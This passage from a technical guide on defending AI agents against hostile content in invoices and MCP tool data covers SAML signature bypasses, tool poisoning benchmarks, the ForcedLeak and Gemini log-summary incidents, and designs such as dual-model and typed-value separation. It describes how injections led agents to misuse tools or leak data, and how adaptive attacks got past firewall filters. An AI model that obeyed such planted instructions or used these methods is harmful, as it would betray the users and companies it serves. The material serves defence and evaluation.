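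The maintainer released a fix in version 1.18.0 in March 2025 but kept both parsers, because removing one would have broken other programs. GitHub points out that the library would have been safe in this case, even with two parsers, if it had taken the hash from the block whose signature it had just verified.

According to OSV's *CVE-2025-25291*, version 1.12.4, from an older line of the library, also contained a fix. The fix rejected DTDs and malformed documents, but PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* showed that this was not enough. The two parsers still interpreted namespaces differently, and an attacker could place the extra signature at an extension point in the SAML schemas. The forged document was valid under the twelve schema files that came with the library.

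PortSwigger also exploited a failure in canonicalisation. The Canonical XML standard requires software to report an error if a namespace identifier is a relative address. The software underlying ruby-saml returned an empty string instead, and ruby-saml hashed it as if it were the statement. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) and *CVE-2025-66568* (2025) list version 1.18.0 as the fix for the two flaws.

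Products written in PHP also had the second flaw. SimpleSAMLphp's *Signature bypass vulnerability* (2025) attributes it to a bug in libxml2, the underlying XML library, and tells users to update another component. PortSwigger puts more of the blame on programs that continue after the error. Either way, an assistant that verifies signed invoices should treat any canonicalisation error or empty result as a failed check.

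### Building a new tree

The payment assistant can avoid most of these problems by parsing the invoice once and copying the permitted values into a new tree. Every later step uses this tree, including the clerk's screen, the payment software and the prompt. If the invoice is signed, the assistant verifies the signature before copying the values, using the same parsed document for both.

The following Python code uses `defusedxml`, a package that adds safety checks to Python's own XML parser:

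```python
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET
from defusedxml.ElementTree import fromstring

def only(parent, name):
    found = parent.findall(name)
    if len(found) != 1:
        raise ValueError("expected exactly one " + name)
    return found[0]

def copy_text(old, new, name):
    element = only(old, name)
    if len(element) > 0:
        raise ValueError("unexpected element inside " + name)
    ET.SubElement(new, name).text = element.text

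def rebuild(received):
    old = fromstring(received, forbid_dtd=True)
    if old.tag != "invoice":
        raise ValueError("not an invoice")
    new = ET.Element("invoice")
    copy_text(old, new, "invoice_id")
    supplier = ET.SubElement(new, "supplier")
    copy_text(only(old, "supplier"), supplier, "name")
    for name in ("amount", "currency", "due_date", "memo"):
        copy_text(old, new, name)
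    return ET.tostring(new, encoding="unicode")
```

The parser stops at the DTD and rejects the example invoice. Suppose the platform then resends it without the DTD and the two entity references but leaves everything else as it was. The function returns this text, with line breaks added for display:

```xml
<invoice>
<invoice_id>INV-2041</invoice_id>
<supplier><name>Northfield Paper Ltd</name></supplier>
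<amount>1840.00</amount>
<currency>EUR</currency>
<due_date>2026-11-16</due_date>
<memo>Paper delivery, October. TEXT IN CDATA</memo>
</invoice>
```

The code never copies attributes, comments, processing instructions or text that sits between elements. If the schema has a useful attribute, such as a currency on the `amount` element, the developer can copy it by name. The CDATA text remains because it was part of the memo's value, and it must pass the same length and character checks as any other memo.

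A payment system should also validate invoices against the closed schema before projection, so it can reject an invoice with undeclared parts instead of silently removing those parts. Schema validation does not detect comments or processing instructions, and Python's standard parser discards them without notice, so a team that wants to log them needs a parser that keeps them.

The assistant could also write the six values as canonical JSON. XML and JSON invoices would then produce the same kind of prompt text and go through one set of checks, as long as `amount` is a string in both.

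An allowlist of elements works well for small records, but less well for office documents and SVG images, which also consist largely of XML. Their formats define so many elements that few teams could list the ones they need. Word can mark text as hidden, and an SVG file can carry descriptions that do not appear in the picture. A program that extracts all the text from such a file therefore gives the model words that a person opening it would not see. For these files, extracting only the text that would appear on the page is more practical.

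## Schemas supplied by tool servers, and the text the model receives

So far the payment team has written its own schema and controlled the code between the record and the model. With tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the server that sends the records can also supply the schema, and a ready-made client often determines what the model reads. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software libraries.

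### Two places for one result

An MCP client, which is part of the AI application, first asks a server for its list of tools. The server replies in JSON with each tool's name, its description and an `inputSchema` that defines its arguments. It may add an `outputSchema` for the tool's results. The application puts these definitions in the prompt, the model chooses a tool and writes the arguments, and the client sends the call.

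The result has two main places for data. `structuredContent` holds a JSON value, and `content` holds a list of items such as text or images. A server can fill either or both. Suppose the supplier platform offers a tool called `get_invoice`, which returns this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    { "type": "text",
      "text": "Invoice INV-2041, 1840.00 EUR. [CONCEALED TEXT E]" }
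  ],
  "structuredContent": {
    "invoice_id": "INV-2041",
    "supplier": { "name": "Northfield Paper Ltd" },
    "amount": 1840.00,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "due_date": "2026-11-16",
    "memo": "Paper delivery, October. [INSTRUCTION-LIKE SENTENCE]"
  }
}
```

The object in `structuredContent` passes the closed schema, but the concealed text is in `content`, which the schema doesn't cover. A client can therefore validate the object, log a success, and then give the model the text in `content`.

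### What the July 2026 revision requires

The current revision of MCP is dated 28 July 2026. Its rules on results and schemas are in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026):

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Output schema | If a server declares one, its structured results must fit it | Clients should validate the results against it |
| Text copy | Nothing | A server that sends structured data should also send it as JSON text |
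| Results in general | Servers must sanitise them | Clients should validate them before passing them to the model |
| References to schemas elsewhere | Software must not fetch them from the network automatically | Software should reject a schema that fails because such a reference is unresolved |
| Complicated schemas | Nothing | Software should limit their depth, their size or the time spent on validation |

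Declaring an output schema is optional, and a client that skips validation still conforms. The proposal behind the schema changes, McBride and Hungerford's *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (2026), is stricter and requires software to keep validating all inputs and outputs. It also requires a JSON text copy of any array or single value. But in its own example of an array, the text is an English sentence about two users, and the official page has a similar example, so a client can't assume that the text and the data match.

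The rule on references concerns `$ref`, the keyword used to reuse a schema defined elsewhere in the same document or at a web address. If clients fetched such addresses automatically, a malicious tool definition could make them request pages inside the company's network, much as an external entity can in XML. An unresolved reference is also a problem if the validator accepts any value where the missing schema should apply.

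According to McBride and Hungerford, the definition of `outputSchema` before this revision allowed only `type`, `properties` and `required` at the top level, which excluded `additionalProperties`. Servers can now close their output schemas, but they don't have to. The official weather example is still open, so a server could add a `processing_note` to that weather report and it would pass validation.

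### What servers send and clients forward

*Structured Content vs Content*, a survey from June 2026, is based on a reading of the source code of 22 popular open-source servers:

- Eight sent JSON, but only as text. GitHub's and Notion's servers are in this group.
- Ten turned their data into prose, Markdown or another readable format and sent only that.
- Three filled both places.
- One, from the database company Supabase, declared output schemas in its code, but a wrapper removed them before sending. The results went out as JSON text.

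So 19 of the 22 servers never sent `structuredContent`, and a client that validates only that field would have had nothing to check from them. The surveyor picked servers partly to show different approaches, so these numbers are not a reliable estimate for MCP servers in general.

The client half of *Structured Content vs Content* has 19 entries from 18 open-source projects, because the Python and .NET versions of one project behave differently. When a result contains both versions, the clients treat it as follows:

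| What the model receives | Clients | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only `content` | 10 | Gemini CLI, Cline, Zed |
| Only `structuredContent` | 4 | Codex, VS Code |
| Both | 5 | opencode, Google's ADK for Python |

The `content` text reaches the model in 15 of the 19. Some clients have a second route that behaves differently. For example, VS Code forwards both versions when it runs a Claude agent through a separate component. Clients that serialise the entire result can also pass on `_meta`, a field for protocol data such as trace identifiers. One surveyed server puts a whole chart specification in that field.

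Giving the model the text instead of the structured content is sometimes a deliberate choice. When hopegood asked on LangChain's forum, *Why can the model see the structured content*, the reply was that structured content "is meant for your application code, not for the model." On this view, a program uses the data and the model gets a readable summary. This division is sensible when the server is trustworthy, but no schema covers the text the model receives.

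To test closed-source clients, Jim Beno built a server for *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped* (2026). The server put different random markers in the text and the structured data of its tool results, and Beno asked the model to repeat every marker it could see. In the code editor Cursor, three models repeated only the marker from the text. Claude Code and the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps gave priority to the structured data. A model cannot repeat a random marker it never received, so any team can use this method to find out what its own client forwards. The result may change with the next update because the protocol doesn't specify what clients should forward. According to Beno, MCP's maintainers deferred a proposal to clarify this in May 2026.

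### Giving the model the validated object

The remedy is to build the model's text from the object that passed validation and discard `content`. The following code reuses the functions from the earlier sections, and `canonical_json` stands for any library that implements RFC 8785:

```python
from jsonschema import Draft202012Validator

approved = Draft202012Validator(APPROVED_INVOICE_SCHEMA)

def text_for_model(result):
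    if result.get("isError", False):
        return "The invoice tool reported an error."
    received = result["structuredContent"]
    approved.validate(received)
    invoice = project(received)
    name, removed = clean_name(invoice["supplier"]["name"])
    invoice["supplier"]["name"] = name
    return canonical_json(invoice)
```

The first two lines of the function handle failed calls, which the server reports as text in `content` with `isError` set to true. MCP recommends passing this text to the model, but the output schema does not cover it, so the function gives the model a fixed sentence instead, as it does after a failed validation. The model therefore no longer receives details such as a wrong date format, so a team may prefer to map a few known errors to sentences of its own.

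If a server sends JSON only as text, the client has to parse it before validating it, as with any other record inside a string. Supabase's instructions already tell clients to parse the text. If a server sends only prose, the whole result is free text and there is no object to validate.

A client gains nothing by keeping the text when it matches the structured data, and checking for a match is awkward. *What MCP servers actually put on the wire*, an earlier edition of the server survey, shows that MCP's Go library writes an exact copy by default, the Python library adds indentation, and the TypeScript library writes no copy. A client could allow for the indentation by parsing the text and comparing values instead of bytes.

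Discarding the text can break a tool that returns its useful data there. *MCP server*, a bug report about GitLab's command-line tool, describes a server that sent the requested data as text and only page numbers as `structuredContent`. Claude Code prefers the structured version, so its users saw only the page numbers. A closed schema with required fields turns this into a visible error.

The reverse problem occurs when the text is a short summary and the structured data is a table of 250 rows. Passing the full table uses far more of the model's context, so the projection code should select the rows and columns the task needs.

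### Approved copies of schemas

The code above validates against `APPROVED_INVOICE_SCHEMA`, which belongs to the payment team, rather than the server's `outputSchema`. A schema from the party under inspection cannot serve as an allowlist, because a platform operator who wants to send a `processing_note` can declare it in the output schema, leave the schema open, or omit the schema altogether. The result then passes whatever validation the client performs. A server's schema is still useful for catching accidental errors.

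In practice, tool schemas normally accept undeclared fields. In Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's sample, the schemas of all 5,778 tools, from 106 servers, accepted them at the top level.

The payment team can keep its own copy as follows:

1. **Fetch the definitions** with the same account that the assistant will use, because a server may show different tools to callers with different permissions.
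2. **Write a closed output schema** for each tool the assistant needs. The server's schema is a convenient draft, but the team closes every level, adds length limits, and deletes fields that the model doesn't need.
3. **Copy in any external parts.** If a schema refers to a web address, its own text stays the same when someone changes the page at that address, and so does its hash.
4. **Store a hash** of the canonical form of the definition received, together with the server's address, the approver's name and the date.
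5. **Compare** whenever the client fetches the list again. If a tool's hash has changed, the client withholds that tool and shows a person the differences.

Hashing each tool separately keeps one edit from disabling the rest. MCP has a similar rule for certain malformed definitions, under which the client leaves out the faulty tool and continues with the others. A new tool has no stored hash, so the model doesn't see it until someone approves it.

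The stored address should be the one in the client's configuration. Servers report a name and version with each result, but nobody verifies these, so the MCP specification warns against relying on them for security.

Even a harmless correction to a description will change the hash and stop the tool until a person reviews it. This is a small burden for an assistant with three tools, but a company with hundreds will probably want to review changes to rarely used tools in batches and leave those tools off in the meantime. Ready-made software can do part of this work. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, MCP-Scan inspects tool descriptions, pins trusted tools and checks allowlists.

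The server behind an unchanged definition can still return different data, so the client has to validate every result as well.

### Hidden text in tool definitions

A tool definition is itself a JSON record from someone else, and the model reads it before it has called anything. This one has concealed text in four places:

```json
{
  "name": "get_invoice",
  "description": "Returns one invoice. [CONCEALED TEXT F]",
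  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Invoice number. [CONCEALED TEXT G]"
      },
      "detail": {
        "enum": ["short", "full", "[CONCEALED TEXT H]"],
        "default": "[CONCEALED TEXT I]"
      }
    },
    "required": ["invoice_id"]
  }
}
```

This schema is valid. An `enum` protects a record because the team that wrote the list chose its values, but here the server chose them. JSON Schema also doesn't require a default to be one of the permitted values. The tool's name can carry text too. MCP recommends that names have at most 128 characters and use only English letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, which is enough for a sentence with underscores between the words.

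Placing instructions in a tool's definition is known as tool poisoning. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured it with 1,348 test cases based on 45 real servers. Each case added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine tools and gave the model an ordinary request. The attack succeeded if the model followed the poisoned description and misused a genuine tool. The model never had to call the poisoned tool, so refusing to run unfamiliar tools would not have helped.

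Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against o1-mini, 70.2% against Phi-4 and 61.8% against GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explicitly refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models, several much newer, in 45 attack scenarios. They ran each model directly through OpenAI's interface and through 11 agent frameworks, which connect a model to its tools. The tools really ran, and a separate server recorded any stolen data it received.

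| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| All 18 models | 22.9% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The overall rate counts any run in which the model at least sent the attacker's tool call. Secret data demonstrably reached the attacker's server in 12.1% of those successful runs. The scenarios differ from those in *MCPTox*, so comparing the two averages doesn't show how much models have improved. Still, the low rates for the two Claude models show that a model can learn to resist most of these attacks. However, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes described the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

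Nine of the frameworks had similar rates, between 23% and 26%, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in the code of any of them. Two had lower rates for incidental reasons. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, rejects a tool whose name duplicates another's, and AG2, at 4.6%, restricts how tools run. A team that wants to filter tool definitions will therefore probably have to add the filter itself.

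Scanning descriptions for suspicious wording is the easiest filter to add. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios. It also rejected nine of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%), which would have blocked legitimate tools.

Neither benchmark gives separate rates for text in defaults or `enum` values. In 26 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios, the text is in the tool's description.

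### Removing, approving or rewriting definition text

A client could strip all descriptions and leave only names and types, but the model would lose information it needs. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classifies the text in 1,856 tools. For 77.21% of the tools, the parameter descriptions contain constraints, such as the required form of an input. Among the main descriptions, 27.75% contain constraints and another 7.00% give security guidance. MCP recommends using the description to tell the model, for example, how long a shopping basket remains valid.

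These figures measure what stripping would remove, not how many tasks would then fail. The damage probably depends on the tool. A model can guess what `get_invoice` needs from the names alone, but it may well get a search tool's date format wrong.

Approving the text keeps this information, provided the approver sees all of it. An approval screen can fail in the same way as the clerk's invoice screen. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes how invisible tag characters created a gap between the approval view and the tool definition in three server implementations. The client should therefore run the character check on every string in a definition, including keys and `enum` values, before a person reads it. The screen should then show the complete JSON, not just the tool's title and a shortened description.

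For a small number of tools, the payment team can write the definitions itself:

```json
{
  "name": "get_invoice",
  "description": "Returns one invoice by its number.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^INV-[0-9]{4,8}$",
        "description": "For example INV-2041."
      }
    },
    "required": ["invoice_id"],
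    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The model reads this version, and the client uses the platform's original only to compute the hash. The team has left out the optional `detail` argument, so the server uses its default behaviour. Any arguments that fit the team's schema must also fit the server's, and the team should test this with a few calls before deploying the assistant. When the platform changes its definition, the hash changes, and the team knows to check whether its own version still works.

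## Fields that must carry free text

The instruction-like sentence in the invoice's memo has passed every check so far, and any pattern strict enough to block it would also block ordinary prose. The payment team instead has to decide which model, if any, reads the memo and what that model may output.

### Two incidents

In September 2025, the security company Noma disclosed a flaw called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents. Companies can put a Web-to-Lead form on their websites, and each visitor's answers are saved as a sales lead. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), the form's Description field accepts up to 42,000 characters, and Agentforce could carry out instructions hidden there when an employee later asked about the lead. An attacker could then have sent customer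 data to an expired web domain still on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses, as Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* explains.

A limit of 140 characters would have left the attacker 0.3% of that space. This makes an elaborate instruction much harder to write, but a short one still fits, and sales staff may need longer descriptions. Salesforce said in a statement quoted by the news site Salesforce Ben that its patches instead stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

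Tenable (2025), another security company, found a similar flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google tool that summarises server logs. Web requests usually include a User-Agent header that names the visitor's browser, but the sender can write anything in it. Tenable put instructions in this header and sent the request to a test victim's service, which logged it. When the victim asked for a summary of the log, the assistant followed the instructions, which the victim could see only by clicking "Additional prompt details". Google has since fixed the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

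A tighter limit on the browser field would have solved the problem. Ordinary code can convert the header into a version number and a browser name from a fixed list, and record anything it doesn't recognise as "other". Investigators can keep the original header in a log that the assistant doesn't read.

### Withholding the text or passing it by reference

The payment assistant can prepare a payment without reading the memo, so the projection code can leave `memo` out of the prompt while the clerk still sees it on the screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest something similar for a booking assistant, which can look up free times in a calendar without access to event descriptions.

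Withholding is harder if the text has to go somewhere. Suppose the company wants each bank transfer to include the supplier's memo. The acting model, which chooses and calls the tools, can handle the memo without reading it:

1. Ordinary code stores the memo under a new name, such as `TEXT_1`, and puts that name in the record in place of the memo.
2. The acting model reads the record and calls the payment tool with `TEXT_1` as the note.
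3. The orchestrator, which is the ordinary software that runs the tools, replaces `TEXT_1` with the stored memo just before the call.
4. The tool sends back a confirmation that does not repeat the memo.

The last step is easy to overlook. If the payment tool returns the complete transfer, the memo reaches the acting model after all.

Simon Willison proposed the two-model pattern, or dual LLM pattern, in 2023. The privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text. When a task requires interpreting that text, a second, quarantined model with no tools reads it. The orchestrator stores the quarantined model's answer under a separate name. For example, the quarantined model can find an email address in a letter, and the privileged model can then use the stored name to send a message to that address without seeing it.

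The untrusted text still exists, and someone may read it later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a reply drafted by the quarantined model can contain instructions aimed at the recipient's AI system, or confidential data from the material the model was given. A memo in a bank transfer can also end up in the prompt of another company's assistant.

The privileged model also cannot base a decision on text it cannot read. An agent that fixes software bugs has little chance of succeeding if it must guess what is wrong without reading the bug report.

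### Typed values instead of text

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) have a quarantined model read the text and fill in a small form. The privileged model receives only the form. Each field holds an integer, a floating-point number, a true-or-false value, or a choice from a list that the developer has written and checked. A form may combine several such fields or hold them in short arrays.

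For the memo, the payment team could define the form with this closed schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "kind": { "enum": ["goods", "service", "correction", "other"] },
    "delivery_month": { "type": "integer",
                        "minimum": 0, "maximum": 12 },
    "mentions_other_invoice": { "type": "boolean" }
  },
  "required": ["kind", "delivery_month", "mentions_other_invoice"],
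  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A `delivery_month` of 0 means the memo doesn't give a month. An accurate reading of the example memo produces `{"kind":"goods","delivery_month":10,"mentions_other_invoice":false}`. Many model providers can force a model's output to fit a schema, and ordinary code should validate the result again before passing it on. The form can be filled in 4 × 13 × 2 = 104 ways. Whatever the supplier writes in the memo, the privileged model receives one of these 104 results, and the payment team can review them all in advance.

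The list of permitted types excludes short strings, because the sender would still choose the words. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a looser design for a coding agent, in which a quarantined model turns untrusted documentation into a formal description with method names of at most 30 characters. They say only that such limits minimise the risk, and 30 characters are enough for a command of several words.

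A number can encode text, although Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer cannot contain an instruction because an instruction needs free text. An integer within the I-JSON limit can encode seven English characters, so a long array of integers could hold a paragraph. Jacob and colleagues keep arrays short to prevent this. The danger is probably small, because the privileged model would have to notice the code and decipher it, and in Graves's tests models rarely did that with invisible characters unless they could run programs. Still, setting a minimum and maximum value for each integer is easy and removes most of the capacity for hidden text.

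### Three tests of typed values

Jacob and colleagues built an ordinary and a protected version of each of three agents. The shopping agent searches for products in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million items, and reads customer reviews that GPT-4o wrote for the experiment. In the protected version, the quarantined model gives each review one score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and another for its relevance. The privileged model receives the median scores and the number of reviews. The attack was a claim, added to one review, that the product was a banned substance.

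The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined model converts the other person's messages into a list of time slots, each chosen from a fixed set. It stores the meeting's description under a name, which the privileged model can use without reading the description itself. The attacker asked for the user's full calendar.

The bug-fixing agent worked on 180 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Its form has fields for a bug category, the expected size of the repair and a list of suspicious places in the code. File names are strings, so the researchers numbered all the files before the run. The quarantined model returns a file's number, which ordinary code converts back into the name. A separate model that is not given the bug report then writes three repair plans, and a quarantined judge picks one by its number. The attack text was a request for an unrelated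 file.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The protected shopping and calendar agents did as well as the ordinary ones, because scores and time slots contain most of the information those tasks require. The protected bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often than the ordinary one. A bug report explains in words what went wrong and what should have happened, and much of that doesn't fit in categories and line numbers.

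Each test used one fixed attack text, so the zeros would be weak evidence on their own. The main reason to trust them is that the design gives the sender's wording no path to the privileged model, and the tests confirm that the software followed the design. The protection also has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. It needs at least two models, and the researchers had to test several versions of the bug-fixing form before they found one that worked well.

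### Valid but false values

A typed value cannot add a command to the prompt if the developer wrote every option and limited every number. It can still be false, and a false value can do as much damage as a command. A due date of 2026-10-16 instead of 2026-11-16 has the right format and makes the company pay a month early. An attacker's bank account number passes every format check because it belongs to a real account. Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from the attacks they aim to prevent, and their attack success rates don't measure it.

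False values can arise in two ways. A supplier can enter a false amount in the amount field, which an ordinary payment program would also accept. Or the sender can put instructions in the memo that cause the quarantined model to misreport its contents. The schema doesn't prevent this, because the model still reads all of the hostile text and the schema limits only the form of its answer.

Yu and colleagues give an example of a false value in a tool result. A user asks an assistant to send a payment to Doctor John. The assistant looks up the doctor's email address, but the result contains a sentence giving the attacker's address instead. The assistant then calls the correct tool with the attacker's address. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this attack would get past their defence, and they did not test it. The benchmark they used, AgentDojo, mainly tests whether an attacker can make an agent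 call a tool it shouldn't.

How much harm a false value can do depends on what the developer has connected to it. Suppose that, under the payment assistant's instructions, an invoice of the kind "correction" replaces an earlier one and needs no new approval. A memo that gets the quarantined model to choose "correction" then works as well as a direct command to skip the approval. A true-or-false field called `safe_to_pay` would be worse, because it would let the sender's text influence whether the sender gets paid.

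Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare what an attacker gains from an injection with what the attacker could do without one, and in two of their examples the difference is small. In the first, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can make the model wrongly answer yes, but the attacker could also get a yes by putting a real invoice in the folder. In the second, a CV can make the quarantined model report too many years of experience, but the candidate could also have claimed those years openly.

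This comparison works only if each model call contains text from one sender. If a single call processes ten CVs, one candidate's hidden text can lower the scores of the other nine, which no candidate could do by lying about their own experience. The assistant should therefore use a separate call for each record.

When several independent people have written about the same thing, taking the median of their scores limits the influence of each. Suppose four honest reviews of a product have scores of 7, 8, 8 and 9, and a manipulated fifth has a score of 0. The median remains 8, while the average falls from 8 to 6.4. An attacker who wants to move the median far needs to control about half of the reviews.

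An invoice has only one author, so taking a median does not help. The assistant can take the bank account from the company's own supplier file and compare the amount and due date with the purchase order. Values derived from the memo can help sort invoices for the clerk, but they should not determine whether the company pays or whom it pays.

### Extracting the needed text

Sometimes the acting model needs actual wording, for example to summarise an email. A model can then extract the relevant part or clean the whole text, but the sender may still have influenced the resulting text.

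Yu and colleagues' tool result parsing has two modules. The extraction module starts before any untrusted data arrives. When the agent decides to call a tool, the software prompts the model to specify the expected data, its format and its limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. Once the result arrives, the model extracts only the data that fits this description.

If the agent needs a long text, extraction may leave in an injected sentence. The second module therefore gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it doesn't, the text passes. Otherwise, the software can reject the text or ask the model to remove the words that triggered the call.

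They tested this on AgentDojo's 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with three models:

| Model | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.86% | 7.93% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Extraction | 54.64% | 1.74% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Extraction and tool-call check | 48.45% | 0.19% |
| llama-3.1-70b | None | 49.48% | 10.49% |
| llama-3.1-70b | Extraction | 38.14% | 1.56% |
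| llama-3.1-70b | Extraction and tool-call check | 28.87% | 0.34% |
| qwen3-32b | None | 83.51% | 10.33% |
| qwen3-32b | Extraction | 63.92% | 0.77% |
| qwen3-32b | Extraction and tool-call check | 45.36% | 0.11% |

The averages understate how well the attacks worked, because they cover three kinds of attack and one run with no attack, which counts as 0%. The strongest attack put its instructions under a heading for an important message. Against gpt-oss-120b, it succeeded 26.45% of the time without a defence, 4.53% with extraction and 0.53% with both modules.

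The tool-call check roughly doubled the utility loss for gpt-oss-120b, from about 7 to 13 percentage points. Yu and colleagues found that models that reason at greater length tend to mistake harmless data for a trigger and remove it. For qwen3-32b, the two modules together reduced utility by 38 points. Giving that model the full conversation during extraction raised its score from 63.92% to 72.16%, but made the other two models perform worse.

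The defence reduces task completion mostly in normal use, when there is no attack. Under the strongest attack, gpt-oss-120b completed 56.27% of tasks without a defence and 52.37% with both defence modules, a drop of only about four points. A company that rarely receives hostile records would mainly notice that fewer tasks are completed.

### Tool-output firewalls

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a simpler design. Their tool-output firewall is a model that receives the user's task and the tool's result, and writes the result out again without anything that looks like an injected instruction. These are the figures for GPT-4o on four benchmarks:

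| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, firewall | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | Tasks completed without an attack, firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.69% | 0% | 83.02% | 74.09% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.75% | 16.33% | 72.83% | 64.25% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.30% | 0.30% | Not measured | Not measured |
| τ-bench | 56.09% | 0% | 51.73% | 59.09% |

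The firewall used the same prompt for every benchmark. In AgentDojo, nine tasks repeatedly failed with the firewall in place, but the firewall had removed necessary information in only two of them. In the other seven, the agent had adequate information but made a mistake. Because the firewall rewrote every result, the system produced 2.67 times as many output tokens as an agent without a defence.

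Bhagwatkar and colleagues don't take these good results at face value. They found faults in three of the benchmarks:

- **AgentDojo** sometimes puts the attack text where the necessary data should be, for example over the items and amounts of a bill. The agent can't complete such a task even if it ignores the attack. Some tasks also count as failures because the agent sent one message too many. After repairs, the share of tasks that an undefended agent completed under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%.
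- **Agent Security Bench** adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, attack success without a defence fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. A model can also get a perfect utility score by calling every available tool.
- **InjecAgent** does not measure utility, so a defence that deleted every tool result would get an excellent score.

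They also considered the attacks too easy, because many rely on fixed phrases and conspicuous formatting. They therefore attacked the firewall in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. AgentDojo's own attack never succeeded. Seven templates that disguised the injection as harmless-looking metadata, sometimes next to an obvious decoy, raised the success rate to 12.5%. Finally, an attacking model with information about the defence revised its text up to ten times in response to feedback, which brought the total to 30%. The same procedure had a 75.5% success rate against PromptArmor, a competing filter.

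A filter that held attacks to a 0% success rate when they were fixed failed in almost a third of cases against a persistent one. Yu and colleagues' figures also come from fixed attacks, in AgentDojo, so they may not hold against a persistent attack. A real supplier would probably get less feedback than the attacking model did, but can send many invoices and see which ones the company pays.

### Instructions that belong in the text

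A cleaning model also has to recognise instructions that the reader needs. A supplier may legitimately write "please quote order 77 with your payment", which has the same form as an attack. Deleting it could leave the supplier unable to match the payment to the order.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, measured this problem with 89 tasks for command-line agents. They moved a necessary piece of information from the user's request to a file or other output that the agent would normally see. Next to it they placed an unrelated instruction, such as one to save the operating system version. The agent had to use the information and ignore the instruction.

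All six defences tested, including Bhagwatkar and colleagues' firewall, reduced how often agents followed the unrelated instruction, but mostly by suppressing the necessary information as well. One cleaning method, SIC, cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini followed the unrelated instruction from 65% to 3%. The model's task completion rate also fell, from 36% to 1%, because SIC removed the necessary information along with the instruction.

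Another defence, Task Shield, did much better with GPT-5.4 mini, which followed the unrelated instruction 7% of the time and still completed 33% of its tasks. The two other models tested did not show this improvement. Task Shield relies on the defended model to judge what is relevant, so its quality varies with the model.

Command-line work depends more than most on instructions found in files, so a payment assistant should lose less from cleaning. But the team can't assume that a cleaner that works well on news articles will preserve what matters in invoices.

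### Filters in code and filters in models

Ordinary code applies the same rule whatever the text says, whereas a model that reads the text can be influenced by it:

| Treatment of the memo | Who reads the memo | What the sender can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the field out | Ordinary code only | Nothing through this field |
| Pass it by reference | Ordinary code only | Whoever reads the text at its destination |
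| Convert it to typed values | Quarantined model | Which permitted value comes out |
| Extract part of it | Extracting model | Which text comes out |
| Clean it | Cleaning model | Which text comes out |

The deterministic treatments are easier to test because a developer can check that `memo` is absent from the prompt without running any model. With typed values, a model reads the text and ordinary code enforces the type, so the type is guaranteed but the value may still be false. Extraction and cleaning give no such guarantee, and developers have to measure their success rates again for each model and each new kind of attack.

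None of the experiments described here measured the effect of removing fields with ordinary code alone. Jacob et al., Yu et al. and Bhagwatkar et al. all used a model to process the untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner et al. describe a design that withholds calendar descriptions but don't measure its effect. Removing a field stops attacks through it because the text is no longer there, so that needs no experiment, but we don't know how many tasks an assistant would fail without the field.

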